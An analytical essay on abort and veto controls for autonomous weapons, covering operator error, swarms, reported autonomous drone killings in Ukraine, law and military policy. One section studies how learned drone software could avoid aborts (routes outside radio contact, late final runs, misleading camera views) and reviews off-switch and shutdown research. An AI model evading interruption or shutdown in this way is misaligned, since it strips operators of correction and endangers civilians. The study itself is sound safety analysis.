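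A short calculation shows how the same operator can improve poor software and spoil good software. Let r be the chance that the software is right, s the chance that the operator corrects a wrong choice, and f the chance that the operator changes a right choice to a wrong one. The share of correct outcomes is

r × (1 − f) + (1 − r) × s

The operator improves on the software only if s/f is greater than r/(1 − r). The operator must be more than 1.5 times as likely to correct an error as to introduce one when the software is right 60 percent of the time, and more than 9 times as likely when it is right 90 percent of the time. A veto may have worked well because it did not prompt people to reconsider every choice.

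The formula weights all errors equally. When a missed stop may kill a pedestrian and a needless one wastes a minute, the operator can introduce many more errors than the formula's limit and still be worth having.

In an earlier experiment, however, performance was clearly better when the software needed a person's approval to act than under either manual control or a veto. *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002) reports that 12 people each supervised one, two or four simulated drones, with software advice that was right either always or 95 percent of the time.

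The software's reliability does not explain the disagreement, because by the formula above people should have had even less to add at 95 percent than at 90. Perhaps the advice was easier to check, or approving each step kept the operators involved. With 12 participants, some of the difference could also be chance. In Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, the version with a 30-second veto let one person handle the most vehicles, but that does not measure how well people catch mistakes. I would not use these studies to choose between approval and veto for a weapon, because none of them put much weight on the case where the operator does not answer in time, which is where the two arrangements differ most.

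*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, 2014) combined results from 18 experiments on how automation affects people who have to step in. More automation improved performance while the system worked and tended to reduce workload, but it worsened performance when the system failed and reduced situation awareness. The harm was most likely once automation went from helping people analyze information to helping them select an action. In a weapon, that is roughly the step from marking vehicles on a screen to recommending which one to hit.

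An abort is mostly a response to failure, so it tends to become less effective as the rest of the system improves. The system as a whole may still be safer. Suppose, as an invented example, that a weapon makes 5 wrongful attacks in every 100 and its operator stops 60 percent of them, which leaves 2. A more automated version makes only 2, but its less attentive operator stops just 20 percent, which leaves 1.6. If the new version made 3 instead, 2.4 would remain, which is worse than before. An armed force cannot tell which case applies by watching the weapon on ordinary days, because it seldom fails then and the operator has little to do.

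Software can recover some of that attention by raising alarms. In another experiment that Barnes and colleagues review, a software assistant helped people supervise robots while they also looked for targets. The assistant's errors were either mostly false alarms or mostly missed problems. People searched better when the errors were mostly false alarms, because they could dismiss those with one glance at a map. When the assistant mostly missed problems, they had to keep checking the map. A system that warns that somebody may be near the target could therefore be set to give too many warnings rather than too few, as long as the operator can check them quickly.

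### Aborting a swarm

A swarm is a group of vehicles that coordinate, so a person directs the group rather than each vehicle. According to Bode and Watts, WB Group claims one operator can control ten Warmates in a coordinated attack, and STM describes tests of the Kargu-2 in groups of up to 20. They also cite earlier research that found many advertised swarms were actually under remote control or following a preset program.

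The simplest abort stops the whole group. If one of 20 vehicles is about to hit the wrong target, stopping them all prevents one wrongful attack but also 19 rightful ones. The abort is worthwhile only if the wrongful attack would do more than 19 times as much harm as losing a rightful one, and an operator may run out of time while deciding whether it would.

Even a group order may not stop every vehicle. If each of 20 vehicles has a 95 percent chance of receiving and obeying the order, independently of the others, the chance that all of them stop is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent, and on average one continues.

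An operator can instead stop a single vehicle, which requires knowing which one has made the mistake. The number of vehicles and their workload contribute to the difficulty, and the Fort Campbell exercise never tested whether a commander would spot one going wrong. Swarm software may add to the difficulty by sharing out targets among the vehicles. If the operator calls off one vehicle but the target stays on the shared list, the software may send another. The operator would then have to remove the target from the list, and would need a display that clearly distinguishes calling off a vehicle from removing a target.

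The opinion article *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) argues that decisions in such a network come from many sensors and vehicles interacting, not from one separate judgment. If so, there may be no single moment when an operator can see the swarm make a wrong choice, and the operator may see only where the vehicles are heading.

### Two cases with no link

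In two reported cases, drones chose their targets after all contact with an operator had ended. The evidence for the two cases differs considerably.

The first took place around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine. Ten Ukrainian drones flew toward the front, cut their communications, searched an area with onboard AI and attacked what they found, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Castellanos-Jankiewicz says at least two people died. The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, and became public only in June 2026. Ukraine's government has not confirmed it, and Ukraine officially has no weapon that selects and attacks targets without human involvement.

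Kokhanovskyy makes drones and has an interest in showing what they can do, though he may well be telling the truth. According to craigssmith, in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, he told New Scientist that the drones sent no video in this mode. Any knowledge of who died must then have come from another source, such as another drone or soldiers who arrived later. More generally, weapons with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video for an inquiry to examine, according to Small Wars Journal.

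If the account is right, the operators gave up the abort on purpose. They could call off the attack until they switched the drones to autonomous mode. After that, the only protection for anyone in the area was the boundary the operators had set and their belief that nobody but enemy soldiers was inside it.

The second case has more physical evidence. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a small Russian fixed-wing drone, exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes the New York Times investigation that made the case widely known. Operators are thought to have programmed the drone to fly to the gas station, where its software would look for propane tanks and pick one to hit.

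| Claim | Who established it |
|---|---|
| The drones had no antennas for contact with an operator | Ukrainian investigators, from wreckage |
| The group of about six drones sent no radio signals | Ukrainian experts and officials |
| Such drones carried an Nvidia minicomputer | Times reporters, who photographed one in each of two other drones; Nvidia identified the model from the photographs |
| The software recognized certain types of target | Ukrainian experts, who examined unencrypted code and images |
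| The drone that killed the three people was choosing its own target | Ukrainian officials and experts, who inferred it from the evidence above |

Nearly all the evidence for the last claim comes from one side in the war, though it is specific and consistent. The Times published no picture of the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia, but Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that it is available on resale markets. It costs only a few hundred dollars.

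The lack of antennas in the wreckage is strong evidence that nobody could have aborted the attack. A drone that transmits nothing might still receive commands, but one without an antenna almost certainly cannot. The missing antennas do not show that software chose the target, because a drone that flies to fixed coordinates needs no control antenna either. The case that software chose the target depends on the camera, the computer and the code investigators found on it.

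The immediate cause of the deaths was a failure at moving, one of the four jobs, rather than a bad choice of target. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get around a building near the gas station and exploded there. Digi.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina*, a Norwegian agency report, says that it crashed into a wall and that the debris killed the three people. A pilot with live video might have steered past the building, but the drone would then have gone on to attack propane tanks at a gas station in a city.

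An abort command would have helped only if somebody had wanted to use it. The people who launched the drone had apparently chosen the gas station, where they could expect to find civilians. With a working link, they could have seen who was there and turned the drone away, but they could also have used the link to make sure it hit the tanks.

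## Could a vehicle trained by machine learning come to avoid the abort command?

The drones near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia reportedly had no link because people had cut it or left it out. Training could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, usually in a simulator, and gradually shifts toward those that earn a higher reward. If completed missions earn reward and aborted ones earn none, the software may learn to make an abort less likely.

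### How a reward can favor avoiding the abort

Suppose a simulated attack drone earns 10 points for hitting its target and nothing if the operator aborts. It can take either of two routes. On the open route it stays in radio contact, and the operator aborts 30 percent of attacks. The hidden route runs behind a ridge that blocks the radio, so no abort command gets through, but the extra fuel costs 1 point. The average scores are:

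- Open route: 0.7 × 10 = 7
- Hidden route: 10 − 1 = 9

Training therefore favors the hidden route, as long as the software tries both routes often enough for the difference in score to show. The software can learn this without a survival instinct or any concept of an operator.

Designers can change the scoring to penalize wrongful attacks. If the simulator deducts 20 points for each one, and all the aborted attacks would have been wrongful, the hidden route averages 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 − 1 = 0, so the open route scores higher. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, similarly argues that AI systems in general will not necessarily avoid shutdown, because doing so may serve one of a system's goals but conflict with others. But the deduction works only for mistakes the simulator can recognize, and an abort matters most for mistakes the designers did not foresee.

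Simulated agents do learn to avoid interruption. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes one that left the spot where it was earning reward, disabled its stop button and came back, because the detour lost it little reward compared with the interruptions it prevented. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) provides a standard test of the problem. An agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal, but a cell on the direct path has a 50 percent chance of holding it until the run ends at 100 steps. A longer path includes a button that disables the interruption. If, for illustration, the direct path took 10 steps and the detour 20, the agent would average −30 points on the direct path and earn 30 on the detour.

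### The 2023 story of a drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a summit in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites. A human operator approved or vetoed each strike. Hamilton said the drone killed the operator because vetoes kept it from earning points. After trainers deducted points for killing the operator, he said, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

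After the story spread widely, Hamilton said that he had misspoken. According to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was…*, he called the story a hypothetical case from outside the military and added, "we've never run that experiment". An Air Force spokesperson denied that any such simulation had taken place. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) found no evidence that the incident occurred as Hamilton first described it.

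The story is therefore no evidence of how trained drones behave. It also omits that a drone that cannot fire without a "yes" ends its own chance of scoring if it kills the operator. Attacking the operator helps the drone score only if strikes go ahead unless somebody vetoes them, or if the software can bypass the approval step. Requiring approval removes the reward for silencing the operator but leaves a reward for obtaining approval, for instance by filming a truck from the angle at which it looks most like a missile launcher.

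The drone could learn Hamilton's strategy by trial and error only if the simulator let it destroy the operator and the tower. The War Zone asked why the designers would deduct points for attacking their own side instead of making such attacks impossible.

### Learning methods that ignore interruptions

In their 2016 paper *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong asked how software could keep learning while people interrupt it, without learning to avoid or seek interruptions. In their example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it indoors. Outdoor work therefore earns at most 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to avoid interruptions by staying inside, without ever touching its off switch.

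Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary replacement of the software's chosen action, and not as part of the task. Whether this works depends on how the software updates its estimates. Two common methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step, they move the estimate toward one of these values:

Q-learning: r + γ × (highest Q available in the next situation)

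Sarsa: r + γ × (Q of the action actually taken next)

Here r is the immediate reward, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. In the drone example, the operator's abort replaces "attack" with "turn away" 30 percent of the time. If we ignore γ for simplicity, Q-learning still values the open route at 10, because "attack" remains the best action at its end. Sarsa includes the forced turns, so it values the route at 7. Both methods value the hidden route at 9, so Q-learning chooses the open route and Sarsa chooses the hidden one. Orseau and Armstrong show that Sarsa also becomes safe if, after an interruption, it updates using an action the software would have chosen itself.

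The proof assumes that the software can reach every situation from every other and that it tries every action in every situation infinitely many times. A loitering munition cannot try again after it explodes, so only a simulator that restarts can meet these conditions. The guarantee also holds only in the long run, not after any particular amount of training.

The proof also requires the software to ignore the stop command sometimes, though less and less often, so that it explores enough. Under one schedule in the proof, the software obeys with probability 1 − c/log t after t steps, where c is a constant no larger than 1. With c = 1, it would still ignore about 7 percent of stop commands after a million steps. Designers could accept that in a simulator but not in an armed drone over a town.

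Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for high-scoring behavior could be made safe as easily. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) show that methods that simply maximize total reward, such as evolution strategies, have an incentive to avoid interruptions. They also found that software that ignores interruptions will not learn to avoid damaging itself. In a swarm, interruptions can also change the joint behavior that the vehicles learn, as *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out.

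The biggest limitation for weapons is that Orseau and Armstrong assume the designers have chosen the right reward. An abort of a wrongful attack is often a sign that the reward is wrong. Software that ignores the abort when it learns will not resist the operator, but it will also propose the same attack next time.

### When a machine gains from an off switch

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, take the opposite approach and treat the human's decision as information. In their model, a machine tries to benefit a human but is unsure what the human wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to decide whether to switch it off.

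Suppose the machine believes that an attack is rightful with probability 0.8, which is worth 10, and wrongful with probability 0.2, which is worth −30. Switching itself off is worth 0. The other two options are worth:

- Attack at once: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2
- Wait for an operator who never errs: 0.8 × 10 = 8

The machine gains 6 by leaving the off switch working, because the operator stops only the attacks that would do harm. More generally, if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad.

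Real operators make mistakes. If the operator stops a share s of wrongful attacks and a share f of rightful ones, the gain from waiting is

0.2 × 30 × s − 0.8 × 10 × f = 6s − 8f

This is the first section's formula for the value of an abort, but here the machine calculates it. With s = 0.5 and f = 0.1, the gain is 2.2 and the machine waits. With s = 0.3 and f = 0.4, the gain is −1.4 and the machine does better by bypassing the operator. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off.

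The calculation uses the machine's beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose 20 percent of attacks are wrongful but the machine estimates 2 percent. Even with the better operator, it now calculates a gain of 0.02 × 30 × 0.5 − 0.98 × 10 × 0.1 = −0.68, so it bypasses the person who could have corrected it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites earlier work by Carey, which found that a machine with mistaken beliefs about people's values or rationality can still resist correction. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, the machine will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

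Designers cannot simply make the machine as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies becomes less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also note that if the machine can learn what people want in another way, it may do better to disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

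In the original game, the human knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and shows that a machine may then do best by sometimes acting without asking, even if the human is perfectly rational. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files, but only the human knows which operating system the computer runs. If the assistant always asks, it earns 1 point on average. If it asks about only one type of code and immediately runs the other, where a mistake does little harm, it earns 1.75. Giving the human more information can even lead the machine to ask less often. A drone whose sensors detect more than its operator's screen shows would be in a similar position.

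Garber and colleagues also assume that asking the operator carries no penalty, but in combat the target may escape while the machine waits. If waiting lost more than 2.2 points on average in the example above, the machine would attack at once even with the better operator. The game also assumes that the machine aims to benefit the human, which a drone trained only to collect points for hits does not.

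### Which vehicles could learn this?

| Software | What earns a high score in training | Could it learn to avoid aborts? |
|---|---|---|
| Target recognizer, fixed before launch | Correct labels on images | No, since aborts do not affect its score and it does not choose a route |
| Flight controller, trained in a simulator and then fixed | Completed simulated missions | Yes, during training, if the simulator includes aborts |
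| Flight controller that keeps learning in service | Completed real missions | Yes, at any time |
| Agent that plans and acts using a language model | Completed tasks of many kinds | Possibly, and it may also work out during a mission that an abort would prevent success |

The recognizers in the Ukrainian and Russian drones described earlier appear to belong in the first row. They have no reward during a flight that an abort could reduce. They can still mistake a farmer for a soldier, and the operator may have no link for sending an abort command, but neither failure involves the drone avoiding the command.

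Controllers that fly the vehicle need more care. Orseau and Armstrong point out that interruptions don't harm learning if they begin only after it has finished. A designer could therefore train a controller without aborts, freeze it and then add the abort function. This approach doesn't help if the software keeps changing. In General Atomics' test with the Avenger, staff retrained and reloaded the software in mid-flight.

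In tests in 2025 and 2026, AI agents obeyed most shutdown instructions, but some models often carried on in certain set-ups; clearer wording or a way to verify the sender usually improved compliance (Thorstad; Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, *ShutdownMod*, 2026). Those agents worked on computer tasks, so the results are weak evidence about armed vehicles, but they suggest that a written instruction to obey aborts would not be enough.

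### An abort circuit outside the learned software

Engineers can design the abort to work whatever the learned software does. Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that a stop must rest on controls that an AI agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. In a drone, a separate receiver could check the abort command's code and then disconnect the warhead's detonator, cut the motor or hand the steering to a simple preset maneuver. The learned software's commands would pass through a switch controlled by this receiver, so the software could not override the abort. Flight termination systems already work in much the same way.

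The circuit should be simple and fixed. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment in which engineers used learned software to block a system's dangerous actions, and the system learned to produce inputs that fooled the software.

Even a perfect circuit stops the vehicle only if the command arrives in time, and the learned software may still control the vehicle's route and speed. Behind the ridge, neither the main receiver nor the separate one can pick up the command, so the hidden route still scores 9. Designers could make the circuit abort the attack whenever it loses the operator's signal. The hidden route would then score −1, and training would favor the open one. But jamming would also end many rightful attacks, because this rule treats silence as "stop".

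The software could also learn to leave the operator less time to abort. Suppose the small attack drone in the earlier examples begins its final run 100 meters from the target instead of 300. At 30 meters per second, the run lasts 3.3 seconds, but a warning sign must appear at least 4.6 seconds before impact for the operator to abort in time. The operator could not respond in time to anything that first appeared during the run, even though the abort circuit would work every time. The designers might see this as good tactics, since a short run also gives the enemy less time to react.

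The circuit also cannot help if the operator sees no reason to use it. If the learned software chooses the camera angle or labels the objects on the screen, training may favor angles and labels that lead to fewer aborts. A separate camera feed would reduce this risk, but it would add weight and require more data to be transmitted.

Designers can test for such effects before a vehicle enters service. They could train several copies of the software with simulated aborts and several without, then compare how long each group spends out of radio contact and how late it begins its final run. If the copies trained with aborts consistently leave the operator less time to abort or a weaker signal, they have probably learned to avoid the command.

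## What do law and military rules require, and what else could protect people?

International law obliges armed forces to stop some attacks that they have already begun. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, as a hospital does. They must also do so if it becomes apparent that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.

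The word "excessive" means that a civilian's arrival does not by itself oblige a crew to abort. If a motorcyclist rides toward three resting fighters, the crew has to weigh his life against the value of killing them now. The judgment may be different if the fighters are about to shell a village. A crew may have only a few seconds to decide. An armed force can simplify the decision by ordering crews to divert the weapon whenever a civilian appears. That order is stricter than the treaty and quicker to apply, but it stops more attacks that would have been lawful.

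The treaty does not specify to whom the problem must become apparent. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty falls only on people with the authority and practical ability to cancel the attack. On that reading, a Hellfire crew that first sees a child four seconds before impact breaks no rule by failing to divert the missile, because diverting it takes ten seconds in the earlier example. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards the duty as customary law, which binds all states. The ICRC words it as a duty to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an attack.

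### Does the law require a working abort link?

Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians, and planners must do everything feasible to verify targets and take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons. These duties matter because the rule on canceling attacks, read alone, seems to favor weapons that nobody can watch. If a drone has no camera and no radio, nothing can become apparent to its operators during the flight, and they could not cancel the attack anyway. Under the wider duties, a commander who has both a fiber-optic drone and one that accepts no commands after lock-on may have to use the fiber-optic one in a village. The duty to choose the better weapon applies when that weapon is available, and it does not oblige every state to put an abort link in every weapon.

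McFarland similarly finds, in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, that no treaty rule sets a fixed type or degree of intervention. People must instead be able to intervene enough to meet their existing legal obligations. They need enough information about the attack, the weapon and its surroundings, and enough power to change the weapon's behavior when circumstances change.

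McFarland acknowledges that some treaty provisions suggest a very high standard, but states have long tolerated some missiles that operators cannot steer in flight and mines that armies leave unsupervised for long periods. He therefore treats the requirement as one of managing risk. The person responsible has to watch for developments that would make a violation unacceptably likely and be able to respond. For autonomous weapons, the risks include complex software, situations the designers did not prepare for, and a "runaway failure" that nobody can stop.

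McFarland's test is a sensible way to treat a drone that spends 20 minutes without a link. The commander may have good reason to think an attack in empty desert will stay lawful until impact, but not an attack on a city street, where the chance of somebody new arriving was 86 percent in the earlier example. However, McFarland gives no figure for an acceptable risk, so two commanders could apply his test honestly to the same street and disagree.

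### What the Pentagon requires

US policy is more specific. Under the 2023 Department of Defense directive, testing must give sufficient confidence that an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon will complete its attack within the period and area that the commander and operator intended. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the attack or get more input from an operator before continuing. An earlier version had the same rule for time but did not mention area. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original policy in 2012, concludes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

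If jamming cuts the link, a weapon that has exceeded its limits cannot contact an operator, so it must end the attack. But the rule would not save the child behind the truck in the earlier example, because that drone never exceeds its limits.

The directive also requires a display that shows the system's status and makes clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. Such a display might have prevented the Patriot shootdown near Karbala, where an officer did not realize that readying the launchers would fire them. Trained operators must also have clear procedures for deactivating functions. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behavior.

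The directive sets no required success rate or response time for these controls, and it does not require every autonomous weapon to have an override. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before fielding. Operator-supervised weapons, which have an override, are exempt from this review if they attack only equipment, not people, and defend bases or vehicles, whether crewed or uninhabited. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

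The 2023 revision made the override less dependable for some of the exempt weapons. Scharre explains that the old policy required people to be at the same place as a supervised weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The new policy drops that condition, so a supervisor in another town may need a working network to stop a launcher that someone beside it could power off even during jamming.

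The directive does not cover munitions that an operator guides manually, such as laser-guided ones, even though some of them have a good abort. It apparently does not regulate the method the Hellfire crew uses when it moves the laser spot into an empty field.

This policy is due to change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to be public as of early December. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that an earlier order required companies selling AI to the Pentagon to accept "any lawful use" of their models, which implied that the department would reassess its previous restraints. That suggests pressure for looser rules, but it is unclear what will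 happen to the provisions on stopping an attack.

### Britain and the UN talks

The British government's public statements sound stricter than its policy. In an article for the Lieber Institute, Michael Carey quotes the armed forces minister as saying that there "must be a human in the loop" and also that it must be possible to "take the human out of the loop when required". Carey calls this a contradiction, but the two statements could also describe a weapon with two modes, one for ordinary attacks and one for defense against a salvo of missiles.

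The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can include supervising the weapon live or setting its operating limits. A British weapon could therefore comply without an abort command, as long as somebody had set suitable limits beforehand.

No international agreement settles the matter. A week-long UN conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with a decision to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on rules, but they failed because the convention works by consensus, which lets a single country block a decision. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on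 autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to American and Russian opposition.

Countries in these talks already agree that, when necessary, states should limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Their expert group adopted a report stating this in 2023. Commanders can set all of these limits before launch. The November decision creates no binding duty to let a person intervene or deactivate a weapon, so any such duty would have to come from the next two years of talks.

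### What could work when an abort does not

Most proposals for protecting people move human judgment earlier, when the commander has more time and does not need a link to the vehicle. The table compares them under four conditions, described in earlier sections, that made aborts fail.

| Safeguard | The link is dead | There are only seconds to react | Somebody chose the wrong target before launch | A civilian arrives after launch |
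|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live human veto | Fails, unless silence means "stop" | Usually fails | Helps if the operator sees the mistake | Helps if the sign appears early enough |
| Limits of place and time | Works | Works | Helps only if the target is outside the limits | Makes an arrival less likely |
| Orders given in advance | Work | Work | Help if they cover the case and the sensors detect it | Help under the same conditions |
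| Minimum decision time | No help after launch | Adds time before launch | Helps if the operator uses the time well | No help |
| Checks throughout targeting | Work | Work if people finish them earlier | Help most | No help |

### Keeping a live veto

According to *Meaningful Human Command*, the ICRC wants effective human supervision and timely intervention and deactivation. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and limits on targets, place and duration, so it does not rely on the veto alone. The main reason to insist on a veto is that people who write rules in advance can cover only the situations they foresee. An operator with a clear picture of the situation can react to something nobody planned for, such as soldiers who have tied a white shirt to a rifle.

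Carey replies that having a person approve each attack requires a communications link, time and an attentive operator, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. He accepts that approval can still work where there is no jamming, or with a fiber-optic drone. But he argues that a safeguard that works only in ideal conditions is worse than none, because an operator who approves a machine's targets within seconds is only formally endorsing the machine's judgment.

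Whether it is worse than none depends on what commanders do because they have it. Suppose that a veto stops a share s of wrongful attacks, but that commanders who rely on it launch a fraction x more of them. The veto does more harm than good only if

(1 + x) × (1 − s) > 1, which means x > s / (1 − s)

If the veto stops 30 percent of wrongful attacks, commanders would have to launch 43 percent more of them to cancel its benefit. If jamming and haste reduce that share to 5 percent, an increase of just over 5 percent would cancel it. Carey's claim is therefore plausible for a veto that almost never works, because even slight overconfidence could lead to that increase. However, he offers no measurement of that overconfidence, and his claim is much weaker when the crew has a good link and 20 seconds left.

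### Limits of place and time

Under Carey's proposal, each type of drone would first receive a certified rating for each "program" (the targets it may attack, the rules it follows and how much it does by itself). Then, before launch, commanders would divide a map of the battlefield into cells, classify the risk in each, and set a temporary limit on autonomy there. In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a suitably rated drone could attack a defined class of target without approval. In a cell with a hospital, only drones with a higher rating could choose targets, and the others would need direct human control.

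The drone would carry the map and enforce the limits without a radio signal, using an onboard clock and inertial navigation, which calculates position from the vehicle's own movements. Armies already use similar measures, such as no-fire areas and "kill boxes", which are blocks of territory that commanders open to attack for set periods. An inquiry could also establish who classified a cell, when, and on what grounds.

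The obvious objection is that the map goes out of date. Suppose that civilians enter a supposedly empty cell once every 48 hours on average, at random, and that the commander will accept a 5 percent chance that somebody has arrived. The classification can then last at most

−48 × ln(0.95) = 2.5 hours

The period has to start when somebody last checked the cell, so a drone launched an hour and a half after that check has one hour left. Civilians also don't arrive at random, since whole families may leave at once when shelling begins in the next village and cross the empty cell together. Carey concedes that the main difficulty is keeping the classifications correct as the battle moves.

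The drone may also be wrong about where it is. Inertial navigation drifts without outside references, and Carey would refuse to certify a drone for a cell if the drone's position were too uncertain. In an invented example, the position estimate drifts by up to 50 meters a minute during a 20-minute flight. The error can reach a kilometer, so the drone has to stay a kilometer inside every boundary. In a square cell three kilometers wide, it can use only the central square kilometer, one-ninth of the area. Drones that compare the ground below with stored pictures could use more of the cell.

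Heavy jamming may prevent a drone whose period has expired from ever receiving a new classification, which would waste the sortie. Commanders who lose many drones this way will be tempted to draw larger cells and set longer periods, which would weaken the protection without anyone formally abandoning it.

### Orders given in advance

S. Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes in *Meaningful Human Command* that commanders write an "advance control directive" before they deploy an autonomous system. She models it on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Commanders would likewise decide, while they have time to deliberate, what the system may do when events move too fast for them or too slowly to hold their attention.

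They would have to prepare by working with the system in trials, exercises and simulations. Simulations would slow down a fast system so that people could examine each decision, and speed up a surveillance submarine that does almost nothing for weeks. Slowing the simulation seems useful for the small attack drone in the earlier examples. If it were slowed by a factor of 60, the drone's ten-second run would last ten minutes, and a commander could see exactly when it stopped responding to new events around the target.

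One weakness of the medical comparison is that patients consent to treatment of their own bodies, whereas the people near a target have consented to nothing. A doctor can also recognize when a patient's instructions do not fit the situation, but a drone can do this only if its designers gave it a way to detect the mismatch. For example, an order to turn away when a child is present will not save a child whom the software labels as equipment. Devitt accepts that a written contract may not fully explain a system's behavior, and the proposal leaves the specific prohibitions and limits for others to write.

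Even a clear order can become ambiguous while the drones are in flight. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm against a particular tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. US definitions leave it unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. A tank moving at 30 kilometers an hour could be 10 kilometers away, and the drones might find a different tank, perhaps one from their own side. An advance order would need to state how far and for how long the drones may search.

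Carey describes a related idea from David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ. Commanders would give numerical weights to the considerations in the law of war, and the machine would use those weights when choosing its actions. A log would record who set the weights. A heavy weight on civilian lives would help protect civilians only if the machine's sensors detected them.

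### A minimum time to decide

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, wants to stop armed forces from reducing the operator's decision to a reflex. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposes a wait of at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Commanders could obtain waivers, and the rule would exclude systems that intercept incoming projectiles. In five seconds, a missile approaching at 900 meters per second comes 4.5 kilometers closer.

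The figure comes mainly from research on drivers who take back control of automated cars. ARI reports that drivers need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of the road, and that they gain little after seven. It also cites research in which position updates that arrived about ten seconds late made combat identification worse. That finding only weakly supports an upper limit, because the harm came from old information, and an operator who studies a live picture for ten seconds still has current information.

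Five seconds is better than one, but the earlier experiments suggest that it is often too little. Students in the tank experiment had 20 seconds for each image, and their accuracy still fell during a two-hour session. If ten recommendations appear together and the same five seconds counts for all of them, the operator has only half a second for each. A rule that timed each attack separately would prevent this, but it would also limit how many attacks one operator could approve in a minute.

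ARI cites the British Tornado shot down in 2003 and says the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. The British inquiry put the crew's time at about a minute. By that estimate, the crew had 12 times the proposed minimum and still fired.

The exclusion for incoming projectiles creates a worse problem, because the rule would protect a friendly aircraft only if the system had already recognized it as an aircraft. The Patriot had classified the Tornado as a missile, and the crew of the USS Gettysburg mistook an American jet for a cruise missile. If a weapon had applied the exclusion based on its own classification or its crew's, it would have skipped the five-second wait in both cases. Designers could reduce this risk by limiting the exclusion to weapons that can hit only small, close projectiles, such as the systems that protect tanks from rockets.

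### Checks throughout the targeting process

CNA, a research organization that works for the US Navy, treats human control as part of the whole targeting process, not just the decision to fire. People exercise control when they write the rules of engagement, gather intelligence, choose the weapon and plan the attack. McFarland similarly distinguishes direct control of a weapon from the wider measures that states use to keep force lawful, including training, target vetting and legal reviews of weapons.

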